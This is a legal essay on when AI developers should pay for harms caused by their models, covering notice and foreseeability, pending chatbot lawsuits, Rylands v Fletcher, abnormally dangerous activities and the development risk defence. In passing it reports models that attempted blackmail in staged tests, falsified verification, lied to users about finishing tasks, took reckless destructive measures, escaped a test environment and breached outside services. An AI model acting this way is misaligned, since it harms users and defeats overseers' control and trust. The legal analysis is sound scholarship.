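A dog can put its owner on notice by growling, and an AI developer may likewise have notice of a danger before anyone gets hurt. Ramakrishnan's footnotes contain examples of most of the possible sources:

- Risk frameworks set out which dangers a company will look for. In 2023 a group of AI companies promised the White House that they would test for misuse, including ways in which their systems might make weapons easier to develop.
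- Statutes in California and New York require leading developers to adopt safety protocols against some very specific kinds of model behaviour. California's list includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- System cards are reports that companies publish on the abilities and risks of particular models.
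- Test results can reveal alarming behaviour. In staged experiments, models have attempted blackmail and even murder.
- Public warnings sometimes accompany a decision not to release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic held one back because it was so good at hacking.
- Incidents at rival firms show that a danger is more than theoretical.

Some of this material is specific. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a *Frontier Risk Report* based partly on companies' answers to a questionnaire. According to the passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the companies reported models that falsified verification, lied to users about whether they had finished a task, and took "reckless excessive measures" to complete a difficult one. An agent that wipes a database because that is the quickest way to clear an error message would fit the last description.

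The companies that reported such behaviour have actual notice of it. Other developers probably have constructive notice, at least if courts expect as much of them as of the asbestos makers in *Borel*. Under that standard, a small company can't excuse itself by saying it never reads its competitors' safety reports.

OpenAI has warned about a specific biological harm and the kind of person who might cause it. In February 2025, the company reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In June 2026, in the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it reported that one of its models had reached that point. If a novice used the model to make a known pathogen, OpenAI could argue about its safeguards, but it could not plausibly claim that no one had foreseen the danger.

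Anthropic gave a vaguer warning in its *Risk Report* of February 2026, which said that highly complex training tasks might one day directly reward a model for seeking power. The company added that it did not then use the extremely long or real-world tasks that could plausibly have this effect. The warning amounts to notice about a training method, so a developer that adopted the method anyway would have difficulty calling the resulting power-seeking a surprise. But it gives little idea of what the model would do with the power or whom it would injure.

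In July 2026, a model that a leading company was using internally escaped from its test environment and caused trouble elsewhere, the first publicly known case of its kind. Researchers had published a primer on the risks of internal use in April 2025, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind had described ways such use could cause harm. The danger was therefore public before the first known escape, and developers whose models escape in future will also have had this incident as a warning.

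Developers have some good replies to this. The staged experiments are contested, and in May 2026 a group of researchers argued that claims about misaligned models (those that pursue something people did not intend) need stronger evidence. A careful company might reasonably have concluded that the blackmail experiments had little bearing on its own product. Safety documents can also be so broad that they cover almost anything. Like the defendant in *Ford v Seymour-Williams*, an AI company could say that it knew of the general danger that agents sometimes overreach, but did not know that this one would mistake a backup for unneeded files.

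The company would find this argument harder to make than the horse's keeper did, because it has usually written the broad description itself. The judges in *Doughty* had to choose a description, but a plaintiff suing an AI developer can quote the developer's own account of "reckless" agents and ask why the court should prefer a narrower one. Ramakrishnan notes that a record of testing can prove a company's diligence, but it also gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew of the risk, which may even support punitive damages.

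If a company has listed nearly every imaginable harm, notice does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The question then is what the company did about those dangers, and a developer that took sensible precautions can still win.

### What the defendants have argued

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app over her teenage son's suicide. Ramakrishnan treats the decision as some initial evidence that victims of egregious chatbot behaviour will be able to find enough proof of negligence to reach a jury. The evidence is fairly weak, because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In January 2026 the press reported that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury will decide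 what the company should have known.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They claimed that OpenAI had brought forward the launch of the underlying model, GPT-4o, to beat a Google release by one day. They said this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that the chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time.

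In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI said that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. The company did not say that the chatbot's behaviour was impossible to foresee.

This defence is about breach, and it is hard to combine with a claim that the danger was unknown, because a company that tests for harm to users' mental health must have thought such harm was possible. But if competent testing found no sign that the model would encourage a suicidal teenager, OpenAI could use the passed test to argue, more narrowly, that this particular failure was undiscoverable. The family's allegation that the testing took only a week therefore matters both to whether OpenAI was careless and to how much a clean result shows about what it could have known.

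Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, had pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. He found none. The developers who were sued all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions. He thinks pleading unpredictability would be disastrous in front of a jury, since jurors would ask why the company released a product it says it could not control.

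That explanation is persuasive, but the finding rests on recent lawsuits that lack variety. Many are against OpenAI, including seven filed in California on a single day in November 2025, and a large share concern chatbots and suicide, already a familiar allegation by then. A developer whose agent did something unprecedented might plead quite differently.

OpenAI has since disputed foreseeability in another case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, which killed her husband. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor, Reese Gourley, is also suing. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known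 what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

The motion doesn't contradict Ramakrishnan's finding, because this argument concerns the user's plans and he was looking for arguments about the model's conduct. OpenAI can say it didn't know what one customer intended, as a gun shop could, without making any claim about how predictable ChatGPT is. Courts have long been wary of holding sellers responsible for what their customers do, and Ramakrishnan quotes the *Restatement*'s example that car dealers have no duty to check whether buyers hold a driving licence. The Kentucky court made a similar distinction in the case of the spilled gasoline.

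The distinction will be hard to maintain in some cases, though. The plaintiffs' allegation that ChatGPT itself encouraged or helped the shooter is about the model's conduct. A bank sued OpenAI in December 2025, making allegations that resemble one of Ramakrishnan's examples. In that example, a chatbot endorses a delusional user's belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he kills her. The chatbot's replies may have helped create the plan that the company says it could not have known about.

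A chatbot company also differs from a gun shop in that the customer may have typed the plan into its product. If the widow's allegation is true, at least part of the plan passed through OpenAI's computers, whether or not any employee read it. Similarly, the owners in *Flanders* might not have been at home to notice the warning signs. A court may have to decide whether a company should have noticed something that only its computers had processed. Several developers now use monitoring that can detect signs of a user's distress, so whether a company "could not have known" depends partly on what monitoring a reasonable company would have had.

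The federal court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's motion by early December 2026. The dispute involves more than foreseeability. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has also had to answer a free-speech defence. The State of Florida is separately suing OpenAI and its chief executive under consumer-protection law. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, describes a September ruling in that case that decided only which court should hear the claims.

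Under a 2025 California statute, a defendant can't escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But a developer could accept full responsibility for whatever its agent did and still argue that the action was unforeseeable, because no reasonable person would have expected it.

### Counting first failures

Whether a failure is the first depends on what one counts. Suppose an AI agent tidying up an Ohio hospital's servers deletes the patient records. A patient then receives a drug she is allergic to because the warning was in her deleted file. The developer later replaces the agent's model with a successor, and the new version does the same thing at a Texas hospital, causing the same injury to another patient. Assume for the moment that nobody had warned of this danger, and that a developer always pays once it has notice.

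If a court counts per model version, both accidents are free failures, because each model had a clean record. New York's highest court treated the bull in *Bard v. Jahnke* this way. The approach has some merit, since retraining can change a model's behaviour so much that its predecessor's record is a poor guide. But the developer knows what happened in Ohio, and a reasonable developer would check whether the new version has the same problem. The rule would also be easy to exploit, because a company that released a new version every month could get twelve free failures a year from a single hazard.

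If failures are counted per developer, the company pays in Texas, but a rival whose agent then wipes a third hospital's records would still get its own free failure. By the same logic, the suicide of a Character Technologies user would not have put OpenAI on notice. This approach suits a rule that requires actual notice, because a company normally learns of its own accidents but may not hear about those of other companies. It would also favour new companies, which start with a clean record.

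If failures are counted per hazard, only the Ohio accident is free, and the developer and its rivals all pay from then on. The definition of a first failure implies this count. But as with the exploding lamp and the cyanide bath, it is hard to decide when two accidents involve the same hazard. Perhaps the Ohio agent took an instruction to free up disk space too literally, while the Texas agent obeyed a malicious email. Both agents deleted patient records without proper authority, but a defence lawyer would describe the Texas accident as a new danger from hostile messages.

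Counting incidents across the whole industry is the harshest method for developers. A serious injury from any AI system would put all of them on notice that AI can cause serious injuries, so even the Ohio patient would recover damages if another AI system had already hurt someone. This overstates what developers should have known, because they can learn very little from a chatbot's conversation with a teenager about how an agent will treat a hospital's servers. Someone who wants developers to pay for every new hazard would do better to argue openly for strict liability.

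The choice matters more as the number of developers grows. Suppose four companies each release three versions of an agent, and every version wipes one hospital's records, causing $10 million of injuries to patients. The twelve accidents would cause $120 million of harm in total.

| Unit of counting | Ohio accident | Texas accident | Free failures among the twelve accidents | Harm that patients bear |
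|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Free failure | Free failure | 12 | $120 million |
| Developer | Free failure | Developer pays | 4 | $40 million |
| Hazard | Free failure | Developer pays | 1 | $10 million |
| Industry, after an earlier AI injury | Developer pays | Developer pays | 0 | $0 |

Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have known at the time. This standard involves no formal count of failures, but in practice it comes closest to allowing one free failure per hazard, especially if courts expect developers to follow research and accidents throughout their industry. If the Ohio hospital settled in secret, however, a rival company might have no way of learning about the accident, and the rival's own first deletion could still be a free failure even though the hazard was no longer new.

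The Ohio patient may have a better case than the table suggests, because warnings matter as well as injuries. If her accident happened after May 2026, her lawyers could cite METR's report to argue that developers already knew agents sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task. She would still have to prove carelessness, for example by showing that the developer let the agent delete records without a backup or a person's approval.

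The Texas patient could easily show that the developer had notice, but she might still lose. If the developer had found the cause of the Ohio accident, fixed it and tested the fix properly, a jury could decide that it had taken reasonable care. She would then recover nothing, but this would not be a free failure, because the developer would have won through care rather than ignorance.

The hospitals are in a weaker position than their patients. The cost of rebuilding the records may count as purely economic loss, and Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid such losses only in narrow circumstances. Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the hospitals. The developer might therefore owe them nothing for either accident, no matter how foreseeable the deletions were.

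## Strict liability for dangerous activities and its limits

The patient injured when an agent deleted the Ohio hospital's records would be much better off under strict liability, because she wouldn't have to show what a careful developer would have done. But a court can apply strict liability only through a recognised doctrine. Apart from the rules on animals and defective products, the most likely candidate is the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which draws heavily on an English case about a flooded coal mine. In both countries, this kind of liability now requires foreseeability. A developer can therefore get a free failure even under strict liability if nobody had reason to suspect the danger.

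### The mine and the borehole

In *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868, mill owners hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Five old mine shafts, filled with soil and rubbish, lay under the site. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through them, ran along disused workings and flooded Fletcher's mine nearby. The engineer and contractor had noticed the shafts and been careless about them, but the mill owners apparently knew of no weakness.

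The mill owners had to pay anyway. The Lords approved Mr Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below. Anyone who brings something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" onto his land for his own purposes generally has to pay for the damage if it gets out, however careful he was. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. If the water had collected there naturally, Fletcher would have had to build his own barrier against it.

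The mill owners didn't know how the water might escape, but it was obvious that it would flood a mine if it reached one. Blackburn wrote of things that the owner "knows will be mischievous" on a neighbour's land. He did not have to decide what should happen when an owner reasonably believes the thing is harmless.

For a while English courts seemed ready to make that owner pay as well. In *West v Bristol Tramways* (1908), a tram company laid creosoted wooden blocks between its rails, and the fumes damaged plants in a nursery garden. Towns had paved with such wood for several years without any known harm. The company was not negligent, but the court held it liable. One judge compared creosote to the wild animals in the old cases. In the *Rainham Chemical Works* litigation, which ended in 1921, a wartime explosives factory blew up because of an ingredient that had never been known to explode,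 and the company running it was liable for the damage to its neighbours. If later judges had built on these cases, English law would have allowed no free failures for dangerous things that escape from land.

The House of Lords decided *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather Plc* in 1993. Eastern Counties Leather, a tannery in the village of Sawston, used a solvent called PCE to degrease pelts. Until 1976 its workers poured the solvent into machines from 40-gallon drums, and their regular small spills added up to at least 3,200 litres over the years. Everyone expected the spills to evaporate, but the solvent sank about 50 metres into the chalk, collected in pools, and dissolved into groundwater that moved eight metres a day towards a borehole 1.3 miles away.

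The Cambridge Water Company bought that borehole in 1976, after tests showed the water was wholesome. In August 1983 an analytical chemist at the laboratory that tested the company's water tested the tap water at his own home and found PCE. Samples from his and his neighbours' houses averaged 38.5 micrograms per litre, while the limit due to take effect in 1985 was one microgram. The company closed the borehole and spent nearly £1 million on a replacement.

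The Court of Appeal awarded the Cambridge Water Company £1,064,886 plus interest, but the House of Lords reversed the decision. The trial judge had found that no reasonable supervisor at the tannery could have foreseen, in or before 1976, that small spills would pollute anyone's water. Lord Goff treated the rule in *Rylands* as an extension of nuisance, the law that protects landowners from interference by their neighbours. *Wagon Mound No. 2* had already made foreseeability a condition of damages in nuisance, so he required it under *Rylands* too. He called the creosote and explosives cases "a very fragile base" for the view that foreseeability was not required.

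The solvent was still seeping out when the case reached the House of Lords, and by then the tannery knew what harm the solvent could do. Lord Goff held that this knowledge did not make the tannery liable, because the pools of solvent had passed beyond its control before anyone could have foreseen the harm. His reasoning would help a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can then copy) and learns of a danger only when it can no longer recall them.

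The rule in *Rylands* is unlikely to be much use against AI developers. In *Read v Lyons*, in the 1940s, the House of Lords refused to apply it when an explosion injured an inspector inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the Lords kept the rule but limited it to exceptional dangers and to damage to land. Lord Bingham said that a defendant who should have recognised such a danger can be liable however unlikely an escape seemed. That would suit a case where a model breaks out of a test environment, but a cyberattack is hard to fit into a rule about things that leave one person's land and damage another's. By 2003, Australia's highest court had already absorbed the rule into negligence.

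### Balloons and boilers

American courts dealt with dangerous new machines well before *Rylands*. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist came down in a vegetable garden in New York City. The balloon dragged him through the garden as he hung out of the car, calling for help. More than two hundred people broke through the fences to rescue him or watch. The balloon did about $15 of damage, but the jury awarded the gardener $90 to cover the crowd's damage too.

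The court upheld the full award without asking whether Guille had flown carelessly. He could not steer, so he took the risk of landing wherever the wind put him. But the judges still relied on foreseeability to hold him liable for the damage the crowd did, reasoning that he should have expected his descent to draw people.

In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York court refused to follow *Rylands* and required proof of negligence to hold the owners of a steam boiler liable. The boiler had exploded at a paper mill, flown onto Losee's land and gone through several of his buildings. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," Judge Earl wrote. He reasoned that Losee was already compensated because he shared in the general good that industry produced and was free to put a boiler on his own land. In a companion case, the court held that the boiler's manufacturer was not liable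 either, because it had no contract with Losee.

The public benefit of boilers did not compensate Losee for his damaged buildings, and boilers in the 1870s were hardly safer than balloons. The judges treated the two differently mainly because they thought industry needed boilers, while Guille was putting on a show. An AI developer would want a court to see its product as something industry needs, as the judges saw boilers.

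### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

Most American states eventually accepted some version of strict liability for dangerous activities. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, in section 520, gives judges six factors to weigh, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, quotes in full. In plainer words they are:

- a high degree of risk to people or property
- a likelihood that any harm will be great
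- the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- how unsuitable the activity is for the place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Judge Richard Posner used the balloon to explain these factors in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990). An accident was likely, and it could have been much worse if Guille had hit the crowd rather than the vegetables. Guille could not have prevented it by being careful, because safety technology for balloons was still primitive. Few people flew balloons, New York was a bad place to fly one with open country nearby, and the public could manage without the entertainment.

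But in the case before him, Posner rejected strict liability. A chemical company had loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a switching yard near Chicago, and the yard's owner had to pay about $981,000 for the clean-up. The owner sued the chemical company, arguing that shipping such a substance through a city was abnormally dangerous. Posner reasoned that tank cars leak when somebody fails to maintain or inspect them, which negligence law can deal with. Strict liability is for risks that care cannot remove, because then the only way to prevent accidents is to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

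Suppose that releasing an untested AI system carries a 10% chance of a $100 million accident, an expected loss of $10 million. If reasonable testing cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $100,000, and the choice between negligence and strict liability matters little for a careful developer. But if the best available testing cuts the chance only to 6%, a careful developer still leaves potential victims with an expected loss of $6 million and owes them nothing under negligence. On Posner's view, only the second case is a good candidate for strict liability.

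Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* reduces the six factors to two conditions. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The earlier version did not expressly require foreseeability, but Lord Goff inferred that requirement, reading the earlier version as limited to activities whose capacity for harm would be obvious to any reasonable person carrying them on. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains the connection by noting that strict liability presupposes someone who creates a source of danger and can control it.

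This condition is easier for a victim to satisfy than the one in negligence, because it concerns the risk of the activity as a whole. If a careful blaster sends a rock farther than any expert thought possible, he is strictly liable, since flying rock is why blasting is subject to strict liability. But in *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles from a Washington farm frightened mother mink into killing their young. The state's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening mink was not what made blasting abnormally dangerous.

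Strict liability therefore covers an unforeseen accident if it is of a foreseen kind, and lawyers can argue about the "kind" just as they did over the exploding lamp and the cyanide bath. It may not cover a hazard that nobody suspected. If the activity seemed safe, it didn't qualify as abnormally dangerous when the accident happened. If it qualified because of some other danger, the new harm may fall outside the rule, as the harm to the mink did.

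### When flying became ordinary

Early aviation law imposed strict liability for damage on the ground. The Uniform Aeronautics Act, a model statute from 1922 that about twenty states adopted, made aircraft owners liable even if the pilot had been careful. The first *Restatement* classed flying as ultrahazardous in 1938.

In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft*, a plane had run out of fuel and come down on the roof of Crosby's garage in West Seattle. When the Washington Supreme Court decided the case in 1987, the *Restatement (Second)* still recommended strict liability for ground damage from aircraft, but most states required proof of negligence. The majority declined to follow the *Restatement*, reasoning that flying had become common and that careful people could now keep the risk low. In Britain, Parliament has kept aircraft owners strictly liable for ground damage, so a legislature can evidently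 keep strict liability after a technology becomes common.

The history of aircraft liability is the best precedent for applying strict liability while a technology is young and switching to negligence later. By the time American courts required proof of carelessness, they could draw on decades of accident investigations to judge what a careful pilot does. It is a weaker precedent for first failures because everyone knew from the start that aircraft could crash into houses.

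### Risks that run one way

Posner judges liability by its effect on people's behavior, which gives Crosby no particular claim to compensation for the damaged roof. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher defended such claims on grounds of fairness. Motorists expose one another to roughly the same dangers, so each can fairly demand only reasonable care from the others. A pilot exposes a householder to a danger that the householder does not impose in return. Fletcher argued that the victim of such a one-way risk deserves compensation, whatever the social value of flying. If two pilots collide in the air, negligence rules apply because each exposed the other to a similar risk.

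The patients in Ohio and Texas did nothing to the agent's developer comparable to what its agent did to them. When two companies' purchasing agents jointly disrupt a hospital's supplies, the companies are like the two pilots, and the hospital is like the house underneath. Fletcher's argument is weaker for people who injure themselves while using AI for their own benefit, because they at least chose to take part.

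Lord Justice Bramwell had made a blunter argument in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam traction engine on the road set fire to a farmer's hay. Ramakrishnan quotes him as saying that a machine whose earnings cannot cover the damage it does is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed", while the owner of a profitable machine can afford to pay. This argument assumes that the owner's earnings reflect the machine's value to society. Ramakrishnan denies this for AI because so much of the benefit goes to other people.

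*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that it is wrong in itself to delegate a task that affects other people to an instrument incapable of care, even an efficient and low-risk one, because doing so fails to treat those people as worthy of human care. The theory is meant to cover both blasting and injuries caused by algorithms. It doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so it seems to rule out free failures. But the theory is rather broad, because its reasoning also applies to traffic lights and automatic doors, which are incapable of care too.

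The usual reply to all these arguments is that a blameless person deserves fair warning. Someone who stores dynamite knows the risk and can insure, raise his prices or go into another business. The tannery at Sawston had no such choice about its solvent, because nobody suspected the hazard. Fletcher accepted unavoidable ignorance as an excuse, so his theory supports strict liability for known one-way risks much better than for unsuspected ones.

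However, if a legislature announces that developers will pay for whatever harm their models do, they can insure or hold back without knowing what will go wrong. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes announcing strict liability credibly before the first case in which it might apply. That would largely remove the unfair surprise. A court that invents the rule after the accident gives no such notice, which is one reason to prefer a statute. Lord Goff also thought Parliament was the proper body to impose strict liability for high-risk operations, because a statute can identify the activities and let people "know where they stand".

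### Applying the test to AI

One reform Weil considers in that article is for courts to recognise training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. He returns to the idea in a 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. His *Your AI Breaks It?*, written for general readers, compares frontier AI to dynamite and to a neighbour's pet tiger. Henson thinks some much narrower systems might qualify too. Her main example is a tool for selecting patients for extra medical care that favoured White patients over Black ones.

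The first two factors, the degree of risk and the size of the harm, depend heavily on the system. A model that can attack power grids could do great harm, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, relies on an OpenAI test of an advanced model with few safeguards, which led to at least four breaches of outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Reuters reporting that he cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it had caused the Hugging Face breach.

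That incident is good evidence that models can escape, but the reported losses, the answers to a benchmark on exploiting software flaws, were fairly benign. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, rather than data theft or financial loss. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the American Law Institute, which produces the *Restatements*, has limited its project on AI liability to physical harm. The companies whose systems OpenAI's model entered would therefore probably struggle to recover damages under this doctrine.

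Weil and Porcaro's argument is strongest on the third factor, whether care can eliminate the risk. Porcaro thinks safeguards on systems this complex are bound to be imperfect. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) contrasts frontier AI with nuclear power, which regulators know how to make safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no rules short of a ban on models beyond a certain capability would ensure safety. Developers of such systems are in roughly the same position as balloonists in 1822, who could not eliminate the risk by taking care.

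This isn't true of every AI system. An afternoon of testing would have caught the medical assistant's error of recommending an adult dose for a toddler. The bias in Henson's example, the patient-selection tool, was also largely avoidable. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed it in 2019 and traced it to the designers' decision to predict how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were. When they changed what the tool predicted, most of the bias went away. Posner would surely leave avoidable failures like these to negligence law.

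Section 20 is more demanding than the six factors because the risk has to remain when *all* actors take reasonable care, and a terrorist who asks a model for help is not taking reasonable care. On this reading, the danger of deliberate misuse may not count at all, whereas the danger that a model will cause harm on its own still does.

Whether an AI activity is in common usage depends on how a court describes it. Many people use chatbots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Courts treat blasting as uncommon even though many people use the tunnels it helps build. The commentary to section 20, however, extends common usage to supplying electricity and gas, which few firms do but whole communities rely on. An AI company looks more like a power company when it serves a model to the public, and more like a blasting contractor when it trains a model or experiments with one internally.

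Henson would drop the common-usage and place factors for AI. But place could still matter for software, because running a model with hacking skills on a sealed network is safer than connecting it to the internet, much as flying over open country was safer than flying over New York.

The last factor is value to the community, which Section 20 omits. It is awkward to apply to a general-purpose model because the same model may both diagnose illness and write malware.

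For frontier models, the companies' own risk reports probably satisfy section 20's remaining condition, foreseeability, since it concerns the general danger rather than a particular accident. A developer that has warned about models escaping could be strictly liable for an escape by a route nobody had imagined, as long as the escape caused physical harm of the kind people feared. Weil also wants courts to interpret foreseeability broadly when they decide proximate cause, which would help victims whose injuries were unusual.

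Henson would go further and count the inability to foresee harm despite reasonable care in favour of strict liability. She compares AI to early nuclear energy, whose creators also admitted that they did not fully understand its capacity for harm. Her revised test reverses section 20's treatment of foreseeability and would make developers liable for many hazards they could not have discovered. But nobody can foresee every harm from a new product, so the test's other factors would have to exclude ordinary inventions. The nuclear comparison is also less helpful than it seems, because it was well known by the 1950s that radiation could kill.

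### Sellers, common use and dangerous capabilities

Ramakrishnan begins with the case against making developers pay for all misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a crypto wallet and empties it. Hardly anyone thinks the developer should have to pay just for teaching him. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, supporters of strict liability can avoid this result by covering only capabilities that make releasing a model abnormally dangerous, such as designing new pathogens but not sending emails efficiently.

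He doubts that courts would accept even this limited version, because they usually apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In a 1985 case against a gunmaker, Oregon's Supreme Court required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than to result from improper use. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats gun sales the same way. Posner similarly held in his opinion that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances.

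But a gunmaker no longer controls the gun when somebody fires it. A developer that offers its model over the internet runs every request on computers it controls, and it can refuse a request or shut the model down. Porcaro would hold the company hosting a model jointly liable with the user. When a developer trains a model or uses it internally, there is no buyer to blame. A court could also hold a developer strictly liable for harm done with stolen model weights. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide their burglary, and the Alaska Supreme Court still held those responsible for storing the explosives strictly liable. Ramakrishnan's objection remains strong for openly published weights, because a developer that releases them has handed the model over.

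He also expects dangerous capabilities to become common. Anthropic held back a model in April 2026 because of its hacking capabilities, but that same month its co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open Chinese models would match it within eighteen months. If many developers offer such models, section 20's common-usage condition could rule out strict liability.

The aviation cases suggest that strict liability would still cover the years when first failures are most likely if it applied while few companies had a capability and lapsed once many did. But American judges relaxed the rule for aircraft partly because flying had become safer, and a hacking model doesn't become safer when forty companies sell one. A court that applied the common-usage condition mechanically could end strict liability just as the danger was growing, and a legislature would then have to restore it.

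Ramakrishnan's remaining doctrinal objection is that nobody can say where abnormally dangerous capabilities begin. One model might be able to attack critical infrastructure with little human help, another to find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third to find them only in simple code. He sees no deep distinction between these abilities. They differ in how much harm to expect and how strong a justification a release requires, and courts already consider both in negligence cases.

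Weil answers that strict liability is easier to apply because the court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care meant in a technical field. The objection and Weil's answer concern different stages of a case. Deciding which capabilities qualify is hard, but a court or legislature can do it once for a whole class of models, while every negligence suit raises the question of care again. This advantage shrinks if models change so quickly that the classification never settles. Classification isn't hopeless, since California and New York have already specified some dangerous capabilities in their safety statutes, although only to decide what precautions developers must disclose.

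None of this supports strict liability for AI in general. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) warns against applying it to all AI, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, want different rules for different uses of AI and different types of harm. The doctrine fits best where a developer itself runs a highly capable model that it cannot make reliably safe, and fits badly where ordinary testing would have prevented the accident, as with the toddler's dose.

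### Declaring AI abnormally dangerous by statute

A legislature can bypass the argument about factors by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill the advocacy group wrote for US states to adopt, would do this for the development, training and release of frontier models. Developers would be liable without proof of fault and could not defend themselves by showing that the model had acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Companies that only deploy a frontier model would face no liability under the Act.

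The bill draws the line that Ramakrishnan finds so difficult partly by computing power. It would cover developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure each state could adjust, and that control a model capable of causing catastrophic harm. A court would therefore still have to judge capabilities to some extent.

This Act covers only catastrophic harm, which must include at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over twelve months can be added together. Unless her injury was part of a much larger total, the Ohio patient would get nothing under the Act and would have to rely on negligence law.

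One provision also retains a foreseeability requirement. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of the release. The general rule omits those words. If a court read the special provision as replacing the general rule, a developer could keep its free failure for an unsuspected hazard by publishing the model's weights, even though a published model is the hardest kind to withdraw once the danger is discovered. A victim's lawyer would argue that both provisions apply.

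## Product defects that nobody could have discovered

Product liability covers ordinary products as well as abnormally dangerous ones, so a person injured by an AI system has to show only that the system was defective and caused the injury. Although this liability is called strict, makers in most of Europe and the United States can often avoid paying if nobody could have discovered the danger when they sold the product. In Europe, this is called the development risk defence.

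### The compromise after thalidomide

A German company began selling thalidomide without prescription in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. About 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations. Izquierdo Grau traces the development risks defence to this disaster in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, and writes that the company had run no animal or clinical trials. If that is right, the hazard was probably discoverable, so thalidomide is an odd starting point for a debate about defects that nobody could have discovered.

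The European Commission's 1976 draft of a common product liability law would have made manufacturers pay even for defects that nobody could have detected. Three years later the European Parliament proposed to excuse any manufacturer that could prove the defect had been undetectable. The High Court of Justice's *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001) quotes an EU advisory committee's warning that insuring unforeseeable risks would be expensive and might inhibit innovation. It also quotes the Commission's answer that without such liability the consumer would have to "bear the risk of the unknown".

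The directive that the member states agreed in 1985 was a compromise. A product was defective if it did not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and the maker was liable without proof of fault. But the maker could avoid liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Any member state could leave this defence out of its own law.

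### Whose knowledge counts

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 worded the defence differently, making it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence, because a producer could win by showing it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, mainly because the Commission couldn't point to any British judgment that had misapplied the Act. But the court also explained the test. The maker must prove that even the most advanced knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect. Neither the usual practice in its industry nor what the maker itself knew matters. The court's only concession to makers was that the knowledge must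 have been accessible.

Advocate General Tesauro, advising the court, thought that a single scientific opinion could defeat the defence, even if every other expert disagreed. He made an exception for research that had no realistic chance of reaching the maker, such as a study by an academic in Manchuria published only in a local Chinese-language journal. Izquierdo Grau points out that makers would now find it much harder to plead this kind of ignorance because of machine translation.

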